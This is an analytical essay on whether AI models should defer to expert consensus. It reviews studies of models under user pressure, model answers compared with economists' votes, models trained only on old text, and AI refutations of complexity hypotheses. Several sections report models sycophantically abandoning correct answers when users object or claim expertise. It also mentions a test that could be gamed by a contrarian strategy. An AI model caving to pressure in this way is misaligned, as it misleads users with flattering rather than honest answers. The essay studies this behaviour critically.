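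P(user objects | answer wrong) / P(user objects | answer right)

Suppose users object to 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. An objection then has a Bayes factor of 3 in favor of the answer being wrong. A model that was 95% confident in its answer should drop to 86% and keep it, while one that was 60% confident should drop to 33% and change its answer.

Repeating an objection should have almost no effect on a model's belief, because a user who has objected once will probably object again whether or not the answer is right. A specialist's objection deserves more weight on a question that specialists understand better, but a model usually cannot check who is typing. If someone who claims to be a climate scientist denies that the climate is warming, the most likely explanation is that they are not one or that they are testing the model. Elga gives a similar example, a forecaster who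 predicts a rain of eggplants.

By this standard, a model may be behaving sensibly when it gives up a shaky answer after one objection, but not when it gives up a well-established fact or gives in only when the same objection is made a third time in the same words.

### Three studies of pressure

Cheon (July 2026) reported in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* that three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, did not retreat from scientific consensus when users sounded skeptical. Cheon asked the models about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, and varied the user's stance from neutral to strongly skeptical without changing the question. The main measure was how often the models used wording that asserts the consensus.

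On climate questions, strong skepticism from the user roughly tripled such wording in Llama and raised it moderately in Qwen, while Mistral's answers hardly changed. To see why, Cheon trained probes to tell from a model's internal representations whether the user was neutral or skeptical. The best probes were right every time for Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral's answers hardly changed because the model mostly did not detect the skepticism.

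When the user was skeptical about vaccines, however, Llama corrected vaccine myths slightly less forcefully than before. Over five turns of growing skepticism about the climate, it corrected myths more forcefully but stated the underlying facts less firmly. The more forceful corrections are hard to interpret. A user's doubt is not evidence for the consensus, so it should not make a model more confident. But a doubtful reader may need a plainer statement, and word counts cannot distinguish greater confidence from plainer writing.

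Four months earlier, *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) had found that models gave way almost completely to pressure from users. The researchers took 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, in which experts rate their confidence in each finding as very high, high, medium or low, and asked 19 open models to choose the right rating. In some prompts, the user argued for a rating far from the experts' by stating a belief, expressing doubt or reporting that researchers agreed with them. The study also varied how much of the assessment the model could read.

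The table shows the percentage of correct ratings for the models that Cheon also tested. In all but the first column of results, the user appeals to the authority of other researchers.

| Model | Claim only, no pressure | Claim only | With evidence | With research gaps added | With experts' confidence statement added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.9 | 4.3 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.5 | 7.4 | 26.6 | 29.2 | 56.5 |
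| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.8 | 28.3 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 49.6 |

A summary of the evidence helped Mistral and Qwen hold out against the user, but not Llama, which did even worse when the researchers added a section on what remains unknown. Gemma 3 12B also declined, from 26.9% with the claim alone to 11.7% with the research gaps. Koneru and colleagues suggest that an isolated list of uncertainties lets a model reinterpret the evidence in the user's favor. The models' behavior is partly defensible, because gaps in research are a reason for lower confidence, and the user was arguing for "low" confidence on three-quarters of the claims.

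In the condition shown in the last column, the models only had to copy the answer, because the experts' confidence statement usually contains the rating itself. The results are therefore less encouraging than they look, and Llama still got half of the ratings wrong.

UNESCO and University College London presented the third study at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The researchers tested up to 33 leading models in 13 languages (allAfrica, 2026). The models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly (Kitson, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, 2026). The researchers then disputed correct answers from 15 of the models. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes three kinds of pressure: plain disagreement, a claim to be an expert, and arguments from made-up evidence. All 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct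 answers, and most did so at the first objection. *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

The report does not give results for individual models in this experiment, so Illingworth ran a similar test on three popular chatbots, in 27 conversations about three false claims. None changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini began every reply by repeating that the claim was false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, four of them after the user claimed to be a climate scientist. The test was tiny, but it suggests that the average over 15 models hides large differences among them.

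### Why the studies disagree

The choice of models cannot explain the difference between Cheon's result and that of Koneru and colleagues, because both studies tested the three models in the table. Mistral barely reacted to skepticism in Cheon's study but lost nearly all its accuracy in Koneru and colleagues'. This also counts against Cheon's explanation, since a model that adopts a user's opinion clearly responds to what users say, though it may miss a tone of doubt. Mistral also became more assertive in Cheon's longer conversations, so it was responding to something in them.

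The most important difference between the two studies is probably what the user asked for. Cheon's users sounded doubtful but still wanted an answer to the question. The users in the other study named a wrong rating and added, "Please rate it accordingly," which is an instruction as well as an opinion. A model trained to follow instructions might comply without any change in what it would tell the next user. The model also answered with a single letter, so it had no room to write that the experts disagree with the user.

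The questions also differed. Training text contains a great many statements that people are warming the climate, but very few about whether a particular finding deserves "high" or "medium" confidence. Without pressure, Mistral and Qwen were right about the rating only half the time, so there was little reason for them to keep their first answer when challenged. Even a perfectly rational model would change its answer more often on the ratings than on the basic facts, but far less often than these two did.

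In the UNESCO study, the models first answered questions about established science correctly, so that excuse is weaker. The pressure also came after they had answered, and most of the models that gave up an answer did so immediately. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment with false sentences, by contrast, an answer already on the page made a model slightly firmer.

A fall of 31 to 35 points may overstate the sycophancy. If researchers select only the answers that were right, some will have been lucky guesses, and any change will lower the score. Asking the same questions again in a neutral tone would show how many answers change without pressure. The made-up evidence raises a different problem. A model without access to the literature cannot tell an invented study from a real one, so it should give the invented study some weight, though too little to matter when the fact in question is established.

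### Why firmness proves little

A model that confidently repeats expert consensus would do very well in the UNESCO study. It could restate the consensus after every objection and lose no points, since every answer the study challenged was correct. In 1985 the same model would have defended the acid theory of ulcers just as steadily. It would have been right to hold firm against a patient who merely insisted that the theory was wrong, but it would also have held firm against one who brought the results of a well-run treatment trial. A test of firmness would not have distinguished between the two cases.

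When a model changes its answer after a challenge, the reason is just as hard to interpret. If it drops the acid theory of ulcers after a user mentions a bacterium, it may be flattering the user, or the mention may have led it to use relevant evidence from its training, such as the Perth biopsies. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to vary what the user offers, from a bare objection to a sound study, and test both right and wrong initial answers. The sound study should move the model by several decibans more than the bare objection does, whether its initial answer was right or wrong.

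A model's accuracy can hold steady under pressure even if the model doesn't assess the claims. Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model that Koneru and colleagues tested, chose the right rating 54.2% of the time when given only the claim, and its accuracy was the same when the user appealed to authority, while the accuracy of models many times its size fell sharply. But the experts had rated 53.9% of the claims "high", so a program that always answered "high", without reading the claim or the user's message, would have scored almost the same.

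## Questions where experts are divided, silent or wrong

The pressure studies scored models against positions experts had already taken, so a model could do well by repeating those positions firmly. That strategy fails when the experts disagree, when a model's training text ends before they reached their current view, and when they are wrong.

### Fifteen models and a panel of economists

Since 2011 the Clark Center Forum has asked leading academic economists whether they agree with short statements about trade, taxes, finance and other policy. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) gave 885 of these statements to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, and compared the answers with 45,983 votes by 179 economists. They prompted each model to answer as an expert economist on a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", give a brief reason, and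 rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

An answer counted as correct if it matched the most common vote among the panel's economists. The models scored between 45.2% (Grok 4.1) and 64.6% (Gemini 3.0 Flash). The economists matched the most common vote 52.4% of the time, less often than 13 of the 15 models.

The models did worse on recent statements. To find out why, Gürdal and Torul measured the models' error as the number of steps between their answers and the economists' most common vote. They then related this error to the year, the spread of the votes and the share of economists who were uncertain. Once they allowed for the economists' disagreement and uncertainty, the effect of the year shrank by 74% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The error was 0.43 steps larger for each extra step in the standard deviation of the votes. The researchers conclude that models depend on a consensus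 in their training text and fail where there isn't one.

Some of this drop comes from the scoring, which counts the economists' most common vote as correct. Suppose the economists split 80/20 on one statement and 40/30/30 on another. A model that answered like an economist picked at random would be scored correct 80% of the time on the first and 40% on the second, without being any worse at economics. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that the most common vote is not necessarily the right answer.

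Comparing the models with one another doesn't depend on the answer key. The models mostly agreed with one another even where the economists didn't. On the most divisive third of the statements for economists, two models gave the same answer 61% of the time and two economists 31%. On the least divisive third, the figures were 80% and 47%. The five-step scale exaggerates the gap, because "agree" and "strongly agree" count as different answers and the models hardly ever chose "strongly agree". But the correlation between votes, which is less affected by this problem, was also higher for models (0.65) than for economists (0.37).

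Models that weighed the evidence well might agree with one another more than economists do. They would also agree if they were all repeating a majority view learned from similar text. Text prediction at low temperature would lead them to do this, and the researchers ran every model at a temperature of zero. Agreement among the 15 models on a contested policy is therefore poor evidence for the policy.

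### Mild words and high confidence

The models chose "strongly agree" 0.1% of the time, against 13.1% for the economists. Gürdal and Torul attribute this to post-training, which they think makes models avoid extreme positions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models chose "strongly disagree" almost as often as the economists did (2.7% against 3.1%). The models also reported higher average confidence than the economists (7.5 out of 10 against 5.8), so humility doesn't explain why they so rarely chose "strongly agree".

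The researchers also compared each model's written reason with sample reasons for all five positions. This method gave "strongly agree" a weight of 22%, which they take as a sign that the plain answers hide convictions. However, all five weights were between 14% and 24%, close to the 20% that pure noise would produce. The method also matched the panel's most common vote less often than the plain answers did.

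A confidently conforming model should be equally confident however divided the experts are. Grok 4.1 comes close. It had the lowest accuracy and the highest average confidence among the five companies' leading models, and its confidence fell by only 0.7 points out of 10 for each extra step of spread in the economists' votes, compared with 2.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model can lower its confidence in this way by having learned which topics economists argue about, without weighing the evidence, but its users still learn that the question is open.

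### Statements published after the training data ended

If a model answers by recalling what people wrote about a statement, it should do worse on statements published after its training data ended. Gürdal and Torul tested this on two older models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rose by 0.21 steps at its training cutoff (p = 0.028), while Claude 3 Haiku's fell by 0.05, a change consistent with chance (p = 0.664). Gürdal and Torul interpret these results as a difference between the two models' designs.

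The evidence for a divergence is weaker than it looks from either p-value, because similar models can easily produce one significant result and one insignificant one. The two jumps differ by 0.27 steps, with a standard error of about 0.16 calculated from the p-values. If the two estimates are independent, the p-value for that difference is roughly 0.09. Two models are also too few to show a difference between two families.

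Even if there were clearly no jump, that would not show that Haiku weighs evidence. Like the human simulator in the diamond example, a model that has learned how economists think could predict their votes on a new statement.

### What models fall back on

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2025) examines what models do when someone explicitly wants their judgment. Four models voted on policy proposals for 100 invented Americans. As a *delegate*, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a *trustee*, it estimated how good each outcome would be for that person over time, and a formula converted the estimates into a vote. The researchers also recorded each model's default answer, given with no voter in the prompt.

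The table gives the percentage of voters for whom the model voted yes, first as a delegate and then as a trustee.

| Proposal | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More immigration (no expert consensus) | 59 → 77 | 46 → 92 | 66 → 98 | 64 → 100 |
| Allow genetically modified food (experts in favor) | 87 → 96 | 77 → 100 | 96 → 100 | 53 → 100 |
| Higher tariffs (experts against) | 63 → 99 | 57 → 91 | 60 → 56 | 64 → 3 |

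When the trustees gave more weight to the long term, they generally moved toward the expert position on topics with a consensus and toward the model's own default on topics without one. Both may be shifts toward the default. The default already matched the experts on every consensus topic, so the experiment cannot show whether the experts' reasons had a separate effect. On immigration, where there was no expert position, the shift was at least as large.

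Tariffs don't fit the pattern. Both Claude models opposed higher tariffs by default, as most economists do, but as trustees for individual voters they supported them for nearly everyone. The models could state the consensus but did not apply it as trustees. Perhaps this is because protected jobs are easier to count than slightly higher prices for everybody when the question is about one voter.

### Models that have read only old texts

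A model trained only on old texts cannot repeat a consensus that formed later. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test based on this. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, Hassabis would consider it artificial general intelligence.

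The 1911 cutoff makes the test somewhat easier than it sounds. In 1907 Einstein published one of general relativity's central ideas, that someone in a closed box cannot tell whether the box is accelerating or standing still in a gravitational field. In 1911 he used it to argue that gravity bends light. A model trained on everything in print by the end of 1911 would start with both papers. It would still have to work out the geometry and the equations, which took Einstein four more years.

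Several groups have already trained models on old text. The table compares three of these models, using figures from *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) and the developers' descriptions. The last column gives each model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Tokens of text | School science |
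|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 35.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 27.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 23.9% |

### The photoelectric effect

Michael Hla, who built GPT-1900, tried something close to Hassabis's test with earlier physics. Light shining on a metal can knock electrons out. Dim blue light may do this where bright red light does not, which makes no sense if light is only a wave that delivers energy steadily. Einstein explained it in 1905 by treating light as packets of energy.

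After the first stage of training, Hla trained the model further on old physics texts and then used reinforcement learning. According to the model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model receives evidence such as the photoelectric effect or radioactive decay and has to reason about why nineteenth-century physics fails to explain it. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test and a later version did better, though the card doesn't define the scale.

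The score is weak evidence of independent discovery, because the task already assumes that the old physics fails. A model could learn the contrarian strategy of declaring every old theory inadequate.

The rewards can also leak the answer. Picking the right explanation out of 1,000 candidates takes about 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A reward that marks an answer right or wrong supplies at most one bit, and this version of the model had been through 385 steps of reinforcement learning. Someone who knows twentieth-century physics can therefore use rewards to steer a model to it without showing the model a modern sentence.

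### Leaks from the future

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents Talkie as a "vintage" model trained on no text published after 1930. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues point out that it can name the US president in 1936. Its training data must therefore include some later text.

Newer material can reach a model trained on old books in many ways. Libraries stamp and catalog the books, and companies that scan them add notices. The software that turns page images into text can also introduce newer material. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, explain that Talkie's developers avoided modern AI for this step because it can insert present-day facts into a historical page. Post-training is another risk, since the example conversations usually come from living people or current models.

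The makers of TypewriterLM dealt with this last problem by accepting only responses built from words in a pre-1913 source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They also measured how well the model predicted the text of descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Its predictions got worse for events after 1913, whereas a modern model's changed little. This is a useful check on the training text as a whole, but it would not detect a single leaked paper on relativity, which could be enough to spoil Hassabis's test.

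A historical model can also repeat the consensus of its own period. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie's answers call a second world war unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. The model's answers show independent judgment only when they depart from what people thought in 1930 and are right more often than chance.

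### Zahavy's argument about the leap

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind expects language models to fail such tests however large they become. The argument in Zahavy (2026), *LLMs can't jump*, distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case. Induction derives a rule from many cases. Abduction invents a new explanation for something surprising. Zahavy then reasons as follows:

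1. Before general relativity, Newton's theory had one known anomaly, a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers explained it by supposing an unseen planet, Vulcan.
2. With so little data against Newton, Einstein could not have reached the theory by induction.
3. Nor could Einstein have deduced its starting assumptions, because deduction needs assumptions to begin from.
4. So Einstein must have used abduction, and did so by imagining physical situations.
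5. Language models can do induction and deduction but have no mechanism for abduction, so they could prove the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but not propose them.

Zahavy's remedy is to combine language models with models that simulate the physical world.

The argument depends on step 5, which the history of physics does not establish. Einstein imagined falling and accelerating, but that doesn't show that nobody could reach the same idea from text. The published record also held a large clue besides Mercury. Zahavy mentions that experiments had shown that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on, to about one part in a billion. In Newton's theory this is a coincidence, while Einstein's theory starts from it. A reader of the literature could have asked why the two masses always match.

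Existing historical models are too small to settle the matter. GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on school science questions, and TypewriterLM did only slightly better. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters than TypewriterLM, scored 51.6% on the same questions, though some of them are unfair to a model whose knowledge ends in 1913. If a historical model this weak fails to find general relativity, it may lack a mechanism for abduction, or it may be unable to do physics at all.

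### What a fair version would need

Scaling up is difficult because little old text exists in digital form. TypewriterLM's developers had to go through all of their text more than twice to train even a 7-billion-parameter model. The choice of text matters too. Books make up more than 98% of TypewriterLM's training text and scientific papers 0.13%, and all of it is in English, while Einstein published in German. A serious attempt would need physics journals from the period in several languages. It might also need synthetic training data in mathematics and logic that doesn't reveal any later physics.

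Telling a current model to forget everything after 1911 is not enough, because such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, as Yakura and colleagues note. They also say the boundary must hold in the finished system, not only in the model before post-training.

The questions need as much care as the text. In the 1840s, Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off its predicted path, and observers found Neptune almost exactly where he had calculated. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan did not exist, and the explanation turned out to be general relativity. A test that included only Mercury would reward a model that rejects Newton's theory whenever an anomaly appears, so it should include Uranus too. The model should be free to answer that the old theory still holds, and should give a probability for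 each explanation before and after each piece of evidence.

Medicine may be a better field for this test than relativity, because far more training text is available up to 1983 than up to 1911. Researchers could show a model trained on text up to 1983 Marshall and Warren's counts from Perth, followed by the treatment trials, and measure how the probability it assigned to a bacterial cause of ulcers changed.

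### Three hypotheses that fell in October 2026

AI has made new discoveries in theoretical computer science. In October 2026 it refuted three hypotheses about how quickly any program could solve certain problems.

- The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, or ETH, is about a puzzle called 3SAT. It consists of n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for three of the switches, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The question is whether some setting satisfies every rule. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ steps. ETH held that although cleverer programs exist, the number of steps must always grow exponentially with n.
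- The *3SUM hypothesis* held that finding out whether any three of n numbers add up to zero takes about n² steps.
- The *all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis* held that finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps.

OpenAI and Anthropic each produced an algorithm that refutes ETH. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

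2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

in which the exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted the other two hypotheses with an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered and they then simplified and strengthened. It brings the exponents down from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995.

Theorists had shown that a fast program for a certain problem about triangles in networks would also give fast programs for 3SUM and shortest paths, and they took this as a reason to think the triangle problem was hard. Claude found a faster way to solve a lopsided version of that problem by adapting a matrix multiplication method from 1982 so that it does little work on unneeded entries. The results that theorists had taken as evidence of hardness then gave faster programs for 3SUM and shortest paths.

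### How firmly theorists believed them

All three hypotheses were standard. Brunner and colleagues estimate that hundreds or even thousands of published results depended on ETH. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) describes results based on 3SUM as among the first that students learn in courses on the subject. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many researchers came to regard the triangle problem as one of the field's most reliably hard problems.

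These facts show how many people relied on the hypotheses, not how confident they were. A theorist can work out what would follow from ETH without being sure that it is true. Ryan Williams of MIT openly doubted its stronger relative, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. The title slide of his talk *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* carries the figure "~ 1%", apparently as the chance that it was true. Both hypotheses have now been disproved. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried to find a faster algorithm in a similar way, using other algebraic identities, but failed.

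A model that judged the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) by the number of papers relying on it would have been badly overconfident, because a paper that assumes a hypothesis adds no evidence for it. The evidence for ETH was that people had looked for faster algorithms and not found them. If a faster algorithm existed and each serious attempt had a 2% chance of finding it, a hundred independent attempts would all fail about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰), so a hundred failures favor the hypothesis by a Bayes factor of about 7.5. If the attempts all used similar techniques, their failures are much weaker evidence.

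After the refutation, people quickly found other ways to disprove the hypothesis. By mid-November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) had presented a different 3SUM algorithm that takes about five pages to explain and relies mostly on simple subtraction tricks. Perhaps belief in the hypothesis had kept researchers from looking hard enough, though it is also much easier to find a short disproof once somebody has shown that the hypothesis is false.

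### How wrong the experts were

The experts' error was real but small. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces the number of steps by a factor of

(10⁹)^0.0008 ≈ 1.017

or less than 2%, even ignoring the extra work that the new method involves. The ETH algorithm is further still from practical use. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that Anthropic's version overtakes the best older methods on general 3SAT only at about 2^8,600,000,000 variables, after improvements that already lowered the figure. The observable universe has roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Anyone who had predicted in 2025 that no program would make hard 3SAT puzzles easy in practice was still right.

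Brunner and colleagues show that many results based on ETH also hold, in a slightly weaker form, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. That hypothesis rules out only algorithms whose running time has an exponent that grows as the input length n raised to some power below 1, such as n^0.99, and the new algorithms are not that fast. Before October, a model that weighed the evidence well might therefore have given ETH a lower probability than the Satisfiability Hypothesis, while considering both likely.

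### Why a refutation is a better test than a proof

In 2002 three computer scientists proved that a program can always tell quickly whether a number is prime. The proof was a surprise, although theorists had expected for years that the theorem was true. If an AI had found the proof, that would have been strong evidence of its ability but no evidence of its independence, because a model that deferred to experts would also have looked for it.

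The refutations of ETH show that these systems did not treat the experts' view as final, since they found and defended a contrary result. A test scored against expert answers cannot show this, because until October its answer key would have listed ETH as true.

This does not show that the models doubted the hypotheses. A model told to find a faster algorithm for 3SUM can search for one whether or not it expects to succeed. A developer could also assign half of a model's attempts to proving a conjecture and half to refuting it, then publish whichever worked.

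Refutations also had an advantage unrelated to consensus, because a single fast enough algorithm can refute ETH, while a proof would have to rule out every such algorithm. That proof would also show that P differs from NP, the most famous open problem in the field. If ETH had been true, there would almost certainly have been no news about it in October. AI could overturn only hypotheses that were false, and nobody has published how often models tried to refute true ones.

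### When checking can replace judgment

Mathematics is also unusual in that a computer can check an answer. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), an article in the newspaper China Science Daily, reports that OpenAI verified its ETH result with the proof-checking program Lean. OpenAI also asked Williams to lead the work of understanding and releasing the result, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed ETH in 1999. Impagliazzo called the first version of the proof "completely unreadable", and the team produced a clearer one. Lean could check the proof even though Impagliazzo couldn't read it, so nobody had to trust the model's opinion.

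Counterexamples are often even easier to check. In July 2026 an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 about when a formula built from polynomials can be run backwards. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that the result had been verified by the next morning. The essay *Counterexample Machines*, by joseluischavezcalva, explains that such problems suit AI because a general proof must cover infinitely many cases, while one explicit counterexample is enough to disprove a conjecture.

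With a reliable checker, a system can succeed with poor judgment. Suppose that a model's attempts at a refutation are correct once in 10,000 tries. After 50,000 independent tries, the chance of at least one correct refutation is

1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 99.3%

and the checker will pick it out. If the same model answered a medical question correctly once in 10,000 tries, nobody could tell which answer to believe.

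The real search can't have been random, since there are far too many possible algorithms to try that way. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had failed with other identities, and the one that worked, by the mathematician Arnold Schönhage, has a special structure that the algorithm exploits. Choosing a promising approach takes judgment, but it is judgment about mathematics, with quick and certain feedback on each step. It does not involve deciding whether a trial's sponsor hid unfavorable results or whether a sample was mislabeled.

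For the cause of ulcers, the closest equivalent to checking a proof in Lean was a treatment trial. Marshall's trial followed its patients for a year, and critics could still dispute what it showed. Many of the economists' statements are even harder to test, because no one can observe the same country over the same period under different tariffs. On such questions, a model has to judge how far incomplete evidence supports each answer, because it cannot generate thousands of answers and keep the one that passes a check.

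Researchers could still use open conjectures to measure that kind of judgment by asking models for probabilities instead of proofs. They could record how likely a model considers the Satisfiability Hypothesis and a few hundred other open statements, without letting it search for a solution, and score its answers as the statements are settled. They would also need experts' probabilities for comparison, which some theorists are willing to give. In 2018 Williams put the chance that P equals NP at 20%, though at least one colleague thought it was close to zero.

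## How far AI models should depart from expert consensus

A chatbot that disagrees with doctors or economists can influence everyone who consults it, whereas a theorist who gives P = NP a 20% chance affects almost nobody else. Most of the chatbot's users also cannot check its reasons. Even a developer whose model weighs evidence well therefore has to decide how readily it should contradict experts.

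### Chatbots compared with social media

The philosopher Dan Williams regards agreement with experts as one of the main benefits of chatbots. In a March 2026 essay, quoted in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026), he calls language models "a technocratising force" that returns influence to experts after social media had moved it to the public. According to the news site Hvylya, Williams argues that likes and reposts encourage people to perform for an audience and that social media algorithms often amplify alarming and divisive posts, whereas chatbots are built to be accurate and useful. He adds that chatbots can politely take one person through the evidence and answer their particular doubts, which no newspaper or broadcaster can do.

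Williams calls this thesis "highly speculative" and bases it mostly on personal use of chatbots. In another Hvylya report, Williams concedes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that chatbots might reduce the diversity of views in society. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) gives a historical example of the danger. In the 1960s, about 90% of American viewers watched the evening news on one of three networks, which relied overwhelmingly on officials and credentialed experts. The public broadly agreed on basic facts, but the same arrangement helped the government wage a war based on lies.

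The best reply to Williams is that social media is not the only alternative to a chatbot that defers to experts. In 1985, an ulcer patient would have learned more from a chatbot that repeated gastroenterologists' opinions than from strangers' theories on social media, and more still from one that also mentioned the Perth study and explained how little it proved. Williams's argument is a good reason to prefer either chatbot to social media, but not to prefer the one that only repeats expert opinion.

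### An experiment with simulated users

John Burn-Murdoch made a similar case later that month in the *Financial Times* article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, using data from an experiment. According to Hvylya, the experiment used 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey. Several chatbots discussed each topic with users simulated by language models. Half of these users had political views modeled on those of real Americans, and the chatbots knew nothing about the politics of the rest. Burn-Murdoch reports that every chatbot nudged users away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled them toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them toward the center-left.

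No real person changed their mind in this experiment. UnHerd describes how Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's opinion after the conversation:

new opinion = 0.8 × user's opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's reply

Suppose that opinions run from −10 on the far left to 10 on the far right, and that a chatbot always replies at −1. Under the formula's assumption that every user moves a fifth of the way toward the chatbot, a user at 10 ends up at 7.8 and a user at −10 ends up at −8.2, so both move toward the center. Under the same assumption, even a chatbot that flattered the user at 10 by replying at 9 would appear to have a moderating effect, because the user would end up at 9.8. The formula makes a hardliner more extreme only if the chatbot is more extreme than the hardliner.

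The experiment therefore shows where chatbots' replies lie on the political spectrum, not how far they move people. UnHerd points out that the research Burn-Murdoch cited to justify the 20% weight tested models instructed to persuade, which most chatbots are not. UnHerd's accusation that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy is unfair, because he gave half of the simulated users political views to account for it and reports that the moderating effect remained.

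Research on real people gives Williams only partial support. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes experiments in which conversations with models changed people's political opinions. Arguments packed with information worked best, but the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will have little lasting effect on public opinion, partly because most people follow little political news and probably won't start.

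Expert-aligned views are often not moderate, since experts can agree on a position that few voters or politicians hold, but Burn-Murdoch's article also treats the two as if they went together. Its results suggest they differ, because the four chatbots pulled users toward opposite sides of the center, and they should have pulled users toward the same point if all were passing on the same expert consensus. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the most popular chatbots all tend to favor certain parties when people ask how to vote, a question that expert consensus cannot settle.

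### How often a departure has to be right

Suppose that experts are right on 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A model that always defers to them also gets 950. Another model catches 60% of the experts' mistakes but wrongly rejects 5% of their correct answers. It gains 30 answers and loses about 48, so it gets only about 932. To do better than the deferring model, it would have to reject fewer than

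30 / 950 ≈ 3.2%

of the experts' correct answers. In other words, more than half of its departures would have to be right.

In a field where experts are right on only 700 of 1,000 questions, the same model would correct 180 of their errors and get 35 questions wrong that they had right, for a total of 845 correct answers. How far a model should depart from expert consensus therefore depends on the experts' record in that field as well as on the model's skill. The same model should contradict experts more freely where their record is poor and hardly ever where it is excellent.

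Both rates are hard to measure for scientific questions, because researchers have to wait until somebody settles the dispute. The closest evidence comes from forecasting, and it supports caution. On ForecastBench, standard models that were given a market price made their forecasts worse on average when they moved away from it. The calculation also assumes that a model must choose between yes and no. A model that lowers its probability from 95% to 80% still departs from the experts, but if they are right, its error is much smaller than if it had switched to no.

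### Pressure to hold elite views

The economist Robin Hanson worries about too much agreement with expert consensus. People who live under required beliefs usually cope by avoiding the subject or keeping their real opinions to themselves. Hanson argues that a language model can do neither. Its training covers facts from nearly every field, including some that undermine what elites believe, and users expect it to discuss them in detail and be consistent. It is also less able than a person to think one thing and say another. Hanson thinks the result resembles the self-deception of a person under a totalitarian state, which is unhealthy for people and might be for models.

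This argument assumes that elite beliefs often conflict with strong evidence, and readers who responded to Hanson asked for examples. One reader wrote that the pressure is modest and declining. As evidence, the reader said that early models deferred to mainstream medicine, while recent ones are more open to functional medicine, an alternative approach. The same reader thought companies have a reason to relax the pressure, because making a model reason badly about one topic can make it worse at others. Another reader thought the pressure comes from companies wanting to protect their brands and avoid lawsuits.

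A model's openness to functional medicine is poor evidence that it has become more independent, because it may be agreeing with users who like functional medicine rather than weighing the evidence better. A conventional answer also doesn't show that anyone pressured the model to follow the consensus, because learning to predict text favors the majority view even if no developer cares about the topic.

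A researcher could test Hanson's claim without first deciding whether the elites are right, by asking a model separately for its starting probability, the Bayes factor of each relevant finding, and its conclusion. Suppose the model starts at even odds on some claim and considers two independent studies, one with results 10 times as likely if the claim is false and the other with results 5 times as likely. These figures imply odds of 1 to 50, or about 2%. If the model still gives the claim a 90% probability, something other than this evidence is supporting its answer. Models also make ordinary errors in combining evidence, so the researcher would need to compare sensitive topics with uncontroversial ones. If Hanson is right, the gap between the stated and implied probabilities should be larger on the sensitive topics.

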